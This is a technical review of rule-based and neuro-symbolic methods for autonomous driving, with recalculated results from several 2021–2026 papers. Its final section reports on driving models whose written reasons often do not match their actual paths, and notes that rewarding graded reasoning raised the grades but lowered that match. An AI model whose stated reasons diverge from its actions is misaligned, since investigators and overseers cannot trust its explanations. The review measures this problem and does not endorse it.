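The Dallas system has six cameras on the roof of a simulated car. One neural network combines their images into a view from above of a 100 by 100 metre square, and identifies the vehicles, the lane markings and the area where cars can drive. A second network predicts whether each vehicle in that view is changing lane to the left or right, following its lane, or going straight, left or right at a junction. To train the second network, the researchers looked up where each vehicle went next in the recording.

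A third network uses only the front camera and determines only whether a red light requires this car to stop. Kimbrell and colleagues limited it to this question because a pole may carry several sets of lights for different lanes, and it is easier to see a light's colour than to know which cars it applies to.

The system then looks for vehicles that make the same manoeuvre in the same place. Within a sliding 20-second window, it marks where each manoeuvre began and groups nearby marks using DBSCAN, a standard clustering method. Two vehicles are enough to form a group, and the researchers call the group's shared manoeuvre a collective behaviour.

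### The consistency rules

The rules are in Prolog, where `\+` stands for negation as failure. With shorter names, and with some conditions left out, they look like this:

```
red_light(F) :- junction(F), group_crossing(F), \+ ego_in_group(F).
red_light(F) :- junction(F), stopped_vehicle_in_front(F).
hidden_obstacle(F) :- group_lane_change(Start,End,Action),
    F >= Start, F =< End,
    \+ exception(Start,Action), \+ junction(F).
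```

F is the number of the video frame. The first rule infers a red light when a group is crossing the junction and the car isn't part of that group. The second infers a red light when the vehicle nearest the light in the car's own lane has stopped. The third infers an obstacle when a group changes lanes, unless a junction or another known exception explains the change.

Suppose it is raining, and the front camera's network reports no red light. Two cars drive across the junction ahead. The second network labels both as going straight, the clustering method groups them, and Prolog proves `red_light`. This contradicts the first network's output, so the system changes the output to red and can give the crossing cars as its reason.

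Negation as failure can cause errors in the obstacle rule too. If the perception software misses a junction, `\+ junction(F)` succeeds, and a few drivers moving over to turn right count as evidence of an obstacle. The rule can also miss real obstacles, because the printed version accepts any junction in the frame as an explanation for the lane changes, and in a town there is often a junction within 50 metres. Drivers may also change lane as a group because the lane is ending or a lorry is moving slowly in it, so the programmer has to foresee those cases and add them as exceptions.

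### Who wins a disagreement?

When the rules and the detector disagree, Kimbrell and colleagues always follow the rules. They mention gentler options for later versions, such as issuing a warning or running the vision software on the area again.

The question about the red light has only two possible answers, so when the rules and the detector disagree, one of them must be right. Trusting the rules therefore raises accuracy only if they are right in more than half of those cases. Kimbrell and colleagues put the accuracy of their logic at around 95 per cent, falling as low as 70. As a hypothetical example, not taken from the paper, suppose a good detector is right in 95 per cent of frames and the rules in 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They would disagree in 32 per cent of frames, and the rules would be right in only about one in nine of those. So the paper's claim that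 the method will always show an improvement can't be true in general, because the method helps only when the detector is less accurate than the rules.

Missing a red light can kill somebody, while stopping at a green one usually just annoys the driver behind, so a rule that can only add red lights may be worth having even if it is often wrong. But Kimbrell and colleagues also suggest that if a group of vehicles ahead doesn't stop for what looks like a stop sign, the car has probably misread the sign. A car that followed this reasoning would drive past a real stop sign whenever the cars ahead of it did. It would be safer to let other drivers' behaviour make the car more cautious, but to require much stronger evidence before letting it make the car less cautious.

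### The traffic-light results

The researchers recorded traffic in four towns in the CARLA simulator, with 100 or 200 other vehicles and some bad weather. In the first set of tests, the rules were always active, and accuracy rose in all eight recordings, by 5 to 56 percentage points.

Those gains are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the frames had a red light. If 80 per cent did, a program that always answered "red" would be 80 per cent accurate. The paper doesn't give this share, but it follows from the scores it does give. Let q be the share of red frames, a the accuracy, p the precision (the share of "red" answers that were correct) and r the recall (the share of red frames that the system reported as red). The errors are the missed reds, q(1 − r), plus the false reds, q(r/p − r). Together they make up 1 − a, so

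q = (1 − a) / (1 − 2r + r/p)

For the detector in Town 2 with 100 vehicles, a is 0.2446, p is 0.6757 and r is 0.0535, so the share is 0.7554 / 0.9722, or about 0.777. The combined system's scores give the same share, as expected, since both were tested on the same frames.

The last column of this table shows the result of the better of two programs that use no data from the road. One always answers "red" and the other always answers "not red".

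| Recording | Detector alone | With the rules | Best constant answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 47.9% | 85.5% (printed) | 56.0%, "red" |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76.3% | 83.9% | 76.3%, "not red" |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24.5% | 66.7% | 77.7%, "red" |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 50.7% | 84.2% | 50.2%, "not red" |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 40.8% | 55.0% | 56.4%, "red" |
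| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 25.7% | 81.3% | 80.7%, "red" |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35.2% | 40.6% | 67.6%, "red" |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 62.7% | 69.3% | 67.7%, "not red" |

In Towns 2, 3 and 4 with 100 vehicles, the combined system scored lower than a program that always answers "red". In Town 3 with 200 vehicles, it scored slightly higher, but the margin may be a single frame. The smallest frame counts that fit all the printed scores for that recording are 171 in total, 138 of them red, and 139 that the combined system got right.

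The first row contains an error. With the printed accuracy of .8546, the formula says that 180 per cent of the frames were red, which is impossible. Kimbrell's 2025 paper has the same precision and recall for this recording but an accuracy of .9547, which gives the correct share of 56 per cent. The 2026 figure is presumably a misprint, and the real result is ten points better than the printed one. (The combined scores for Town 2 with 200 vehicles don't quite agree with one another either, but the discrepancy is only about one point.)

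Always answering "red" would be useless in practice, because the car would never move. It is also a slightly unfair baseline, because its score depends on the mix of lights in the recording. A fairer test is whether the system reports red more often when the light is red than when it isn't. These percentages are calculated from the same scores.

| Recording | Detector: red frames reported as red | Detector: other frames reported as red | With rules: red frames reported as red | With rules: other frames reported as red |
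|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 | 14% | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| Town 1, 200 | 41% | 13% | 73% | 13% |
| Town 2, 100 | 5% | 9% | 66% | 31% |
| Town 2, 200 | 15% | 14% | 94% | 24% |
| Town 3, 100 | 5% | 13% | 63% | 56% |
| Town 3, 200 | 10% | 9% | 84% | 30% |
| Town 4, 100 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Town 4, 200 | 12% | 13% | 32% | 13% |

The rules do better on this measure. In Town 2 with 100 vehicles, where the constant answer was more accurate, the combined system was still more than twice as likely to report red at a red light as at any other light. The results were strong for Town 1 with 100 vehicles and Town 2 with 200. But in Towns 3 and 4, each with 100 vehicles, the system could barely distinguish red lights from the rest.

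The detector looks much worse. Outside Town 1, it was about as likely to report red when the light wasn't red as when it was, or more likely. These tests show that the rules can improve a detector that barely works, which matters because heavy rain or glare might make a good detector that bad. They don't show that the rules would improve a detector that is working normally. In the five recordings where false reds became more common, a good detector might have done better without the rules.

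The researchers' separate scores for the rules are higher, but they cover only frames with a junction and at least one collective behaviour nearby. They also leave out the first few frames after each change from red to green, to give a new group of vehicles time to form. In Kimbrell's 2025 results for Town 1 with 100 vehicles, the rules alone were 96.3 per cent accurate on the frames that were scored. By the same formula, the light was red in about 91 per cent of them. A car can't leave out the frames after a change, because if it knew when the light had changed, it wouldn't need the rules.

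The recordings are also short. Kimbrell says the two from Town 1 last a couple of minutes each. Neighbouring frames show the same cars waiting at the same light, so several hundred frames may cover only a few junctions, and one unusual junction could explain a poor score like the one in Town 4.

### Stopped vehicles in the road

The obstacle test used four recordings from Town 3 in which a stopped vehicle blocked a lane. The detector alone found the vehicle in 49, 93, 39 and 23 per cent of frames, depending largely on whether other traffic was in the way. With the rules added, the system found it in every frame of all four recordings.

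Kimbrell and colleagues say that every frame in these recordings contained an obstacle and that there was always a group lane change for the rules to find. A program that always answered "obstacle" would therefore also have scored 100 per cent. The test does show that the system can detect an obstacle when a van hides it from the camera. It can't show how often the system would report an obstacle on a clear road, which matters a great deal for a rule that needs only two cars to change lane at about the same place within 20 seconds.

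### Running the rules only when the network is unsure

In the other version of the system, the rules run only when the network's uncertainty is high enough. Kimbrell and colleagues wanted to avoid the computation needed to run them on every frame.

They measure two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the picture, as when rain blurs a light. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience, as when the network meets an animal and has never seen one in training. To estimate both at once, they use evidential deep learning, in which the network produces a number α for each possible answer instead of a single probability. With C possible answers:

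- probability of answer c: p_c = α_c / Σα
- aleatoric uncertainty: −max p_c
- epistemic uncertainty: C / Σα

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each α is one plus the evidence for that answer. If a network has two possible answers and no evidence for either, the values are 1 and 1, and epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of 1. With values of 50 and 50, the network has seen plenty of similar pictures but the evidence is evenly split, so epistemic uncertainty is only 0.02 while aleatoric uncertainty is at its maximum. With values of 99 and 1, all the evidence favours one answer, and both kinds of uncertainty are low.

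For traffic lights, the researchers added noise to the detector and ran the rules when aleatoric uncertainty exceeded a percentage of its average over the recording. The frame counts in this table are again calculated as the smallest that fit the printed scores.

| Recording | Red frames | Detector alone | With the rules | Always "red" | Missed reds, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 75 of 90 | 64.4% | 95.6% | 83.3% | 29, then 1 |
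| Town 2 | 78 of 88 | 61.4% | 83.0% | 88.6% | 33, then 14 |
| Town 3 | 52 of 81 | 61.7% | 84.0% | 64.2% | 30, then 12 |
| Town 5 | 85 of 87 | 79.3% | 94.3% | 97.7% | 18, then 5 |

These are the best results in the paper. The detector was reasonable this time, with very few false reds, and the rules removed more than half of its missed reds in every town without adding any false ones. Always answering "red" still scores better in Towns 2 and 5, but mainly because nearly all the frames there were red. The main reservation is that few frames could have produced a false red, only two in Town 5 and 56 across all four recordings.

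The threshold would need to be adapted before a car could use it, because it relies on the average uncertainty over a whole drive, which can't be calculated until the drive ends. A running average might work instead. The researchers also created the errors by adding noise, which is what aleatoric uncertainty is meant to measure, so these errors were easier for the trigger to catch than errors with other causes would be.

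### Animals that the network had never seen

The animal test is closer to the problem of rare events that motivates the project. The researchers put animals in the road in front of the car, although the training data contained none. The detector missed every one. When high epistemic uncertainty triggered the reasoning layer, recall rose from 0 to 0.29 in Town 3 and 0.33 in Town 4, with no false alarms. Accuracy rose from 93.0 to 95.0 per cent in Town 3 and from 94.0 to 96.0 per cent in Town 4.

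The scores are consistent with recordings of about 100 frames each, with an animal in front of the car in seven frames in one town and six in the other. If so, the system detected the animal in two frames in each town, and the improvement comes from four frames. Longer recordings with the same proportions would also fit the scores, but either way, the system missed the animal in about two-thirds of the frames where it was present.

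It's also unclear what the rules contributed. Kimbrell and colleagues write that the reasoning layer used the uncertainty value to identify the animals, and they don't mention other cars swerving. If the uncertainty value was enough, a single line of ordinary code that reported an obstacle whenever uncertainty was high might have worked as well. Comparing the reasoning layer with that line would have shown whether the rules helped.

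They blame the missed animals on the uncertainty estimates, which didn't always trigger the rules, and say that perfect estimates would bring the results up to those of the version that is always on. Perfect estimates may be hard to achieve. Yu and colleagues, who include two of the same Dallas researchers, found that the usual training pushes evidential networks towards overconfidence, and that the networks tend to misjudge ordinary parts of the scene close to an unfamiliar object, which causes false alarms. They proposed changes to the training to reduce both problems. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, are more pessimistic. Epistemic uncertainty should disappear as a network gets more data, but they showed that in these methods it remains even with an infinite amount. They accept that the methods can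 be useful in practice, but argue that they are useful despite estimating uncertainty poorly.

A trigger based on doubt also misses errors made with high confidence, and better uncertainty estimates can't fully fix this. If a network classifies a brown cow as a patch of brown road with high confidence, it will never call the rules. Ang (2026), in *ASSCG*, makes a related criticism of planners that call a language model when they are uncertain, arguing that the calibration of their uncertainty estimates can be unreliable in rare scenes where road users interact.

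*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different trigger. A car's perception system may have low confidence about a distant object that doesn't affect the route, and high confidence in a mistake about something right beside the car's path. The proposed system therefore generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path through each, and queries a slower model only if the answer would improve the plan. In CARLA, this halved the number of unnecessary queries compared with querying at fixed intervals. With this trigger, the Dallas system would check the light carefully when the car is about to enter the junction, but not when it is already stopped behind a bus. The method still depends on the generated versions including the correct one.

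### The same inference on real roads

Kimbrell and colleagues tested only in simulation and left real data for future work, but other researchers have inferred the state of traffic lights from the behaviour of real drivers. Their results suggest that the basic idea is sound, but that inferences from other drivers should not always override what the car sees.

*Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the movement of vehicles to fill in and correct traffic-light data in recordings from Waymo's cars. The recordings include more than 360,000 nine-second scenes at junctions with signals, but 71.7 per cent of the signal states were missing or unknown, mostly because a car's cameras see only the lights that face it. The method estimates each light from the speed and acceleration of approaching vehicles, giving more weight to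 those near the stop line. It ignores vehicles turning right, since many American junctions allow that on red. If the estimate conflicts with the recorded colour, the method replaces that colour only when the evidence from the vehicles passes a threshold. It then picks the closest match from the combinations of green lights that a real junction allows. A standard crossroads has ten such combinations.

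In the original data, at least one vehicle appeared to run a red light in 15.7 per cent of scenes. After the repair, that fell to 2.9 per cent. Some drop was expected because the method was designed to make the lights agree with the traffic, and it could wrongly change a red light to green when a driver had really run it. A simulation in which the true colours were known gives better evidence. The method got 96 to 98 per cent of the light states right there, although Yan and colleagues had also used that simulation to tune its settings. The method uses data from one second into the future as well as the past, which is fine for repairing a recording but impossible in a moving car.

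*Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Parr, Khatri and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for use while driving. It treats other vehicles' movements as evidence and works out the probability of each traffic-light colour, assuming that drivers are somewhat unpredictable but mostly obey the law. The researchers tested it on 21 difficult real scenes against a standard method that only smooths the detector's readings over time. With the light visible throughout, the new method scored 90.2 per cent and the standard one 88.1. When the light was hidden for the first 80 per cent of each scene, the new method scored 75.4 per cent and the standard one 40.5. With the light hidden all the time, the new method scored 74 per cent using only other drivers' movements.

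Inferring the light's colour from other drivers is wrong about a quarter of the time, so a car can't rely on it to cross a junction, but it is good evidence to combine with a poor view of the light. The advantage of using probabilities is that a clear view of a green light can outweigh one car crossing ahead, while five cars crossing can outweigh a blurred view of green. In the rule-based Dallas system, two cars outweigh even the clearest view of the light. However, its rules are easier to read, and a programmer could change them to require more cars when the detector is confident.

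Drivers also take time to react. In one of Parr and colleagues' scenes, sun glare hid the light for nine seconds. The light turned green at two seconds, and the first driver reacted at four. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced a large set of driving recordings called nuPlan, reports the same difficulty. Labelling lights from the movement of traffic recovered 5.2 times as many states as an object detector did, but the moment a light changed was hard to pin down because drivers react late. The Dallas system may add a further delay. If a group stays active for the full 20-second window, cars that crossed before the change could cause the system to treat the light as red long after it has turned green. The Dallas paper doesn't explain how the rules deal with this.

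### When other drivers mislead

On an empty road, the system has no other drivers' behaviour to use, so it relies on the detector alone. It therefore can't correct the detector's mistakes when a car approaches a deserted junction in heavy rain. The results partly fit this limitation. With 200 vehicles rather than 100, the combined system was better at telling red lights from others in Towns 2, 3 and 4, but worse in Town 1.

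Drivers who break the law give the car false evidence. Kimbrell and colleagues argue that when many vehicles cross at once, it is unlikely that all of them are running a red light. That is reasonable for a steady stream of traffic, but they require only two vehicles, and two cars often follow each other through a late amber. Their paper gives "Irresponsible drivers don't always stop at red lights" as an example exception to a default rule, but the printed rules don't include it.

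The simulator's default settings hide this weakness. According to the tutorial in CARLA's *Traffic manager*, simulated cars follow traffic lights unless a tester sets a probability that they will ignore them. Kimbrell and colleagues report no test with cars that ignore lights, though one would have been easy to add.

The inference can be wrong even when every driver is behaving properly. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) mentions flashing red lights, which drivers treat as a stop sign for all directions, and police directing traffic. It found real scenes in which vehicles in every lane going straight on drove through even though all the lights for those lanes were recorded as red. If a police officer is waving the cross traffic through, the rule's conclusion that the light is red may be false, but the car should still stop.

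The underlying difficulty is that the system considers only one explanation for a conflict. It assumes that it has understood the group's behaviour correctly, and so the detector must be wrong. This is abduction with a single candidate. Kimbrell and colleagues name answer set programming as future work partly so that the system can consider several possible worlds, and a first attempt might look like this:

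```
1 { misread_light ; drivers_ran_red ; police_directing ;
    signal_dark } 1 :- conflict.
```

As with the lost cyclist, each explanation would need its own evidence and penalty. For example, a long stream of crossing cars would count against `drivers_ran_red`, and a person standing in the middle of the junction would support `police_directing`.

The choice of explanation matters when a traffic signal goes dark. Kimbrell and colleagues give a malfunctioning signal as one of the two situations that their system handles, but in their experiments the signals worked and the detector failed. When a signal goes dark, drivers in many places take turns. The car sees a group of cars crossing, infers a red light and stops. This is correct at first, but the car should then take its turn. If cars keep crossing from the sides, it keeps inferring that the light is red and waits at a signal that isn't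 on.

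## How are rules being joined to learned planners and language models?

The Dallas system corrects a car's picture of the road but leaves the choice of path to other software. Four systems published in 2026 apply logic more directly to that choice. All four still use a neural network to produce the path or action, and all include a language model. Two run the logic in the moving car or beside the road, and the other two run it only during training.

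### An answer set program between a language model and a planner

Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, describe a system called NS-Plan. Its inductive half is a neural planner that learns from recorded driving, and its deductive half derives a decision from rules. For each moment of driving, it works like this:

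1. A perception network detects the objects around the car, and a program turns them into facts, such as each object's category, distance, speed and time to collision.
2. A language model, Qwen3, reads the facts and writes three to six suggestions in ASP. Each suggestion names an action, a target speed and a type of reason. The model has to choose from nine actions, such as `nudge_left` and `yield`, and six speeds, from `zero` to `fast`.
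3. A checker sends badly formed or contradictory suggestions back to the language model, with the error messages, until they pass.
4. Clingo combines the suggestions with a fixed set of safety rules and returns one decision.
5. The neural planner uses the decision to produce a path.

Emergencies outrank precautions, and precautions outrank obeying traffic rules and making progress. Suppose the light is green but a pedestrian is 8 metres ahead. The language model might write the first two of these rules, and the rest show one way to express the ranking:

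```
suggestion(keep_lane, normal, compliance) :- green.
suggestion(emergency_stop, zero, emergency) :-
    pedestrian_ahead(D), D < 10.

rank(emergency,3).  rank(safety,2).  rank(compliance,1).
outranked(T) :- suggestion(_,_,T), suggestion(_,_,U),
    rank(T,M), rank(U,N), M < N.
final_decision(A,S) :- suggestion(A,S,T), not outranked(T).
```

Both suggestions hold, but the emergency outranks compliance, so the only final decision is to stop.

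In this system, most of the driving knowledge comes from the language model. The ASP solver, clingo, applies the fixed safety rules and resolves conflicts among a handful of suggestions. ASP does much less here than in the Bremen and Örebro system, where the solver searches for the best explanation of a whole scene. A few lines of ordinary code could probably rank the suggestions equally well, but ASP does leave a clear record of which suggestion was chosen and which facts supported it.

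The checker detects malformed suggestions and contradictions, but it doesn't assess whether a suggestion is good driving. For example, a suggestion to pass a stopped school bus at normal speed is well formed and contradicts nothing, so it would reach clingo and be chosen unless another suggestion or a safety rule outranked it. The published description also has no rule for ties, such as when one emergency suggestion is to brake and another is to swerve.

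### From a decision to a path

The decision reaches the planner by two routes. The network converts it into a list of numbers and combines this with the internal query from which it generates the path, which affects the path's shape. It also learns an adjustment to the car's starting speed. A kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front wheel and one back wheel, then calculates a path from that speed:

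x′ = v cos ψ,  y′ = v sin ψ,  v′ = a,  ψ′ = (v tan δ) / L

Here x and y give the car's position, v is its speed, ψ is its heading and L is the distance between its axles. The prime marks a rate of change. The network supplies the acceleration a and the steering angle δ, and finally adds a correction of limited size:

final path = calculated path + λ · tanh(correction)

Nothing in these steps forces the path to follow the decision. The network learns what `emergency_stop` means by imitating recorded drivers, so if clingo often chose an emergency stop in scenes where the human drove on, the network would learn to drive on when given that decision. An extra training term pushes the network's internal features to agree with clingo's decisions, which favours paths that follow them but doesn't guarantee it. The main results don't include how often the path followed the decision.

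### What the ASP decisions added

The main test was open-loop and used 6,019 samples from nuScenes, a set of real drives filmed with six cameras. Compared with MomAD, a learned planner from 2025, NS-Plan reduced the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's real ones (the L2 error) from 0.60 to 0.49 metres. It also reduced the share of planned positions that hit another road user from 0.09 to 0.07 per cent. The researchers then ran an ablation, adding the parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. The ablation figures come from a single training run, so they differ slightly from the main results.

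| Version | L2 error | Collision rate | Change between successive plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 0.60 m | 0.09% | 0.54 m |
| With the vehicle model only | 0.58 m | 0.11% | 0.47 m |
| With the ASP decisions only | 0.49 m | 0.11% | 0.46 m |
| With both | 0.48 m | 0.08% | 0.45 m |

The ASP decisions account for nearly all of the improvement in L2 error. Neither they nor the vehicle model reduces collisions alone. With both, the collision rate is only 0.01 percentage points below the baseline, a difference of a few positions out of roughly 36,000 planned.

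The third row also covers more than ASP, since it adds the language model, the safety rules, clingo and the learned link to the planner all at once. The researchers didn't report a comparison with passing the language model's own first choice straight to the planner, which they would have needed to show what the solver contributes.

NS-Plan did better on the part of nuScenes in which the car turns, where the collision rate fell from 0.32 to 0.07 per cent and the L2 error from 0.76 to 0.59 metres. Turning at a junction is ordinary driving, although Wei and AbdAlmageed present these scenes as rare and outside the training distribution. The result still gives some reason to think that clingo's decisions helped, because it chose something other than keeping to the lane about six times as often in these scenes as elsewhere. But there is no ablation for these scenes, so the vehicle model may have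 helped as well.

The closed-loop test used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. NS-Plan successfully completed 48 routes (21.82 per cent), compared with about 40 (18.11 per cent) for MomAD. This test has no ablation either, so it is unknown how many of the roughly eight extra routes came from the rules.

Clingo takes 2.46 milliseconds per decision, but the language model takes about a second. In the open-loop test, the language model ran on every frame, but the reported speed of 10 frames per second excludes its running time. In the closed-loop test, the language model updated its suggestions every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, while clingo applied the latest set to new facts ten times a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 21 metres between updates. If a child runs into the road in that time, the car relies on the fixed safety rules or on an earlier suggestion that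 covers the child.

### Rule-based planners as teachers

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and produces a driving action or a path, often after writing out its reasons. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to train a VLA, but no rules run in the car afterwards.

The rules belong to three conventional planners. One keeps a safe gap to the vehicle in front, another adds lane changes, and PDM-Closed generates several paths, rejects the unsafe ones and scores the rest. The researchers ran all three in simulations built from 520 nuPlan scenarios and recorded the constraints, options and scores behind each choice. A program turned these records into plain text describing the scene, the active constraint, the candidate moves and the decision. The VLA, built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, learned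 to write this text and then the path. For each of 59 types of scene, it learned from the planner that had driven best in it.

The test was run open-loop in simulation. It used the rule-based planner's path as the correct answer, so the scores measure how closely the VLA imitates its teachers.

| Training text, three cameras | Average position error at 3 seconds | Paths that missed by too much |
|---|---|---|
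| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% |
| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% |

All three versions used the same network and target paths, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for NS-Plan. The gain comes from the added text, but it is less clear that it comes from the rules in that text. In the paper's red-light example, the concise text lists the distance to the light every half second as 11.6, 9.4, 7.3, 5.4 and 3.8 metres. Subtracting each later distance from 11.6 gives 2.2, 4.3, 6.2 and 7.8 metres. To one decimal place, these match the first four points of the path that the VLA has to produce, which are at 2.17, 4.27, 6.18 and 7.78 metres.

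The text contains the answer in a slightly different form. In the test, the VLA has to write this text itself, so it isn't being given the answer. But it may do better simply because writing the text lets it work out the car's motion one step at a time. A fair control would be a text that gives the same distances and accelerations without mentioning lights, gaps or safety rules, but Gao and colleagues don't report one.

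The VLA also picks up the weaknesses of the planners it was trained on. On a composite score with a maximum of 1, the best planner reached 0.99 when waiting at a red light with nobody in front, but only 0.31 when driving behind a pedestrian. The researchers discarded runs that ended in a collision or off the road, but this filtering can't add examples of good driving. Training on the lane-changing planner alone gave an average error of 3.17 metres, because that planner can't handle most junctions.

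### Rewards from the Highway Code

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) also uses rules only in training. Its small VLA first learned to imitate an automated driver in CARLA. In a second stage, the VLA tried four slightly different actions for each picture, and a program rewarded the better ones.

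The rewards come from three checks based on the UK Highway Code, covering speed, following distance and giving way. A separate vision-language model labels the scene, for example as wet or as having a pedestrian at a crossing. PyReason, a rule engine for temporal logic, uses these labels to determine which checks apply and how strict they should be. A bicycle model projects where each action would take the car, and each applicable check gives +1 for a pass or −1 for a violation. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for passes, minus a penalty for departing from the automated driver's action.

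In an open-loop test on about 3,600 held-out pictures, the pass rate rose from 92.9 per cent after imitation alone to 97.6 per cent with the best of three training methods. Whenever the check for giving way applied, the best model began slowing down, whereas the imitation-only model never did.

The same checks determined both the reward and the score, so some improvement was almost certain. The second stage also kept rewarding imitation, and the average throttle error fell from 47 to 19 per cent, so more practice at imitation could explain part of the higher pass rate. The researchers could have measured how much by running the second stage with the imitation penalty alone, but they didn't.

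In their ablation, removing the check on giving way from the reward raised violations of that rule from 0 to 6.1 per cent. But violations also rose when they kept that check and removed only the one on speed (to 5.4 per cent) or following distance (to 4.4 per cent). This doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. All three checks tend to reward braking, and the best model braked more often than the other two, so it may have learned to be more cautious in general.

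Dagda and colleagues' results for icy roads probably reflect a labelling error. The models trained with the rules always passed the speed check on these roads, while the imitation-only model passed 43.6 per cent of the time, so the rules appear to add something that the demonstrations lacked. But the team recorded its data in clear and rainy weather, and the vision-language model presumably mistook wet tarmac for ice. If so, the rules taught the models to slow down in response to a wrong label.

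### Cars that share facts

The fourth system, described in *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication* (Saz, Xu and Fekri, 2026), lets cars share facts about road users through a roadside unit while they drive. This helps when a car has never seen a road user, for example because a truck hides a pedestrian whom another car can see.

Each car turns a written description of its surroundings into logical facts and sends a limited number, usually 25, to the roadside unit. The unit combines the cars' facts, applies 152 rules taken from the California Driver Handbook, and sends back up to 25 conclusions, such as a collision warning or who has right of way. A small language model in each car uses these conclusions and the car's own description to pick an action, which ordinary control software carries out. As in NS-Plan, the logical conclusions don't determine the final choice.

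The main contribution is the method for choosing which facts to send. Each rule i has a probability c_i of being true, given the facts sent so far. The remaining uncertainty is

H = Σ c_i (1 − c_i)

A rule with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, while one with a probability of 0.98 adds only about 0.02. The car sends the facts that reduce H the most, which tend to be those that settle whether a rule holds.

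The closed-loop test used ten CARLA scenarios with two to four connected cars. With this method, the cars had no collisions and an average driving score of 93.8 out of 100. When the cars chose their facts at random, they scored 46.0 and had 22 collisions according to the results table, though the paper's introduction gives 16. Saz and colleagues traced every collision to a missing fact or warning. In one motorway merge, only one of the two cars on a collision course received the warning.

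Both versions used the same rules and language model, so the experiment shows the value of choosing facts well but does not compare driving with logic to driving without it. Choosing facts at random is also a weak baseline, since simply reporting the nearest objects might have avoided many of the crashes. The written descriptions came from the simulator's scene and contained no detector errors.

### Written reasoning without a solver

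The rival approach uses no rules and gets its common sense from a network that writes out its reasoning. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, a VLA, is a leading example. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model writes a short "chain of causation" linking a driving decision to its cause, such as moving right because of construction barriers. A second network then generates a path for the next six seconds. The training data included 700,000 video segments labelled with this kind of reasoning, mostly automatically.

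The comparison with versions that didn't write reasons is fair because they trained on the same recordings. In difficult scenes, the open-loop error was 0.994 metres for a version that produced only paths, 0.928 for one that first named its manoeuvre, and 0.868 for one that also gave reasons. About half of the gain therefore came from naming the manoeuvre. The same may be true of NS-Plan, whose planner also receives a named manoeuvre. If so, the source of the name might matter less than having one.

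The closed-loop test covered 75 difficult scenes in a simulator built from real recordings. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a drop of less than one scene. The distance driven between events that were the car's fault hardly changed.

| System | Slowest step while driving | Hardest scenes tested | Published check that the path matches the reason |
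|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and AbdAlmageed | About 1 second, for the language model | Turns; 220 CARLA routes | None in the main results |
| Gao and colleagues | No timing published | 59 types of simulated scene | One illustrated example |
| Dagda and colleagues | No timing published | Crossings, rain, "ice" | None |
| Saz and colleagues | A decision every 0.5 seconds | Ten staged conflicts | The researchers read the logs |
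| *Alpamayo-R1* | 0.099 seconds for the whole system | 75 difficult scenes; road tests | Automatic, on generated paths |

Alpamayo-R1 is faster than NS-Plan when NS-Plan's language model is included, and it has driven on real roads. It may also handle rare objects better, because its reasoning network processes the images directly. NS-Plan's language model receives only a list of detected objects. It may well be able to infer from a ball that a child could follow it into the road, but if the detector has no category for balls, the ball won't be on the list and the model can't make that inference.

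NS-Plan is more consistent in its last step, where clingo always returns the same decision for the same facts and suggestions and can't accept a lower-ranked suggestion over an emergency. The language model may still write different suggestions each time.

### When the reason and the action disagree

A written reason is useful to an investigator only if it relates to what the car did. Nvidia's researchers tested this with a simple program that turns each path into named manoeuvres and compares them with the manoeuvre in the text. After ordinary training, 62 per cent matched. When the researchers rewarded the network only for good reasoning, as graded by another AI model, the grades rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but matches fell to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for matching raised matches to 85 per cent and also made the paths more accurate. Even the approach without a solver therefore relies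 on hand-written rules to keep its reasoning consistent with its paths.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested several released VLAs more severely. They changed the meaning of a model's written reasoning, for instance from nudging right to nudging left, and had the model produce a path from the altered text. They then subtracted the effect of a rewording that kept the meaning, and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

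Two models failed in opposite ways. AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated decision but barely depended on it. The path went in the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but on the same dataset, replacing the decision with one from another scene moved the path only about a centimetre more than rewording it did. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model, responded to its text, and changing the text's meaning moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. But it went in its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss.

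The coin-toss figure may be too harsh, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, and a car that nudges right around a truck on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left. A weak response to altered text isn't always a fault either, since a good driving model should rely on its cameras if somebody plants a sentence saying that the road is clear. Still, if a model can drive safely without following its stated reason, it isn't using that reason to drive.

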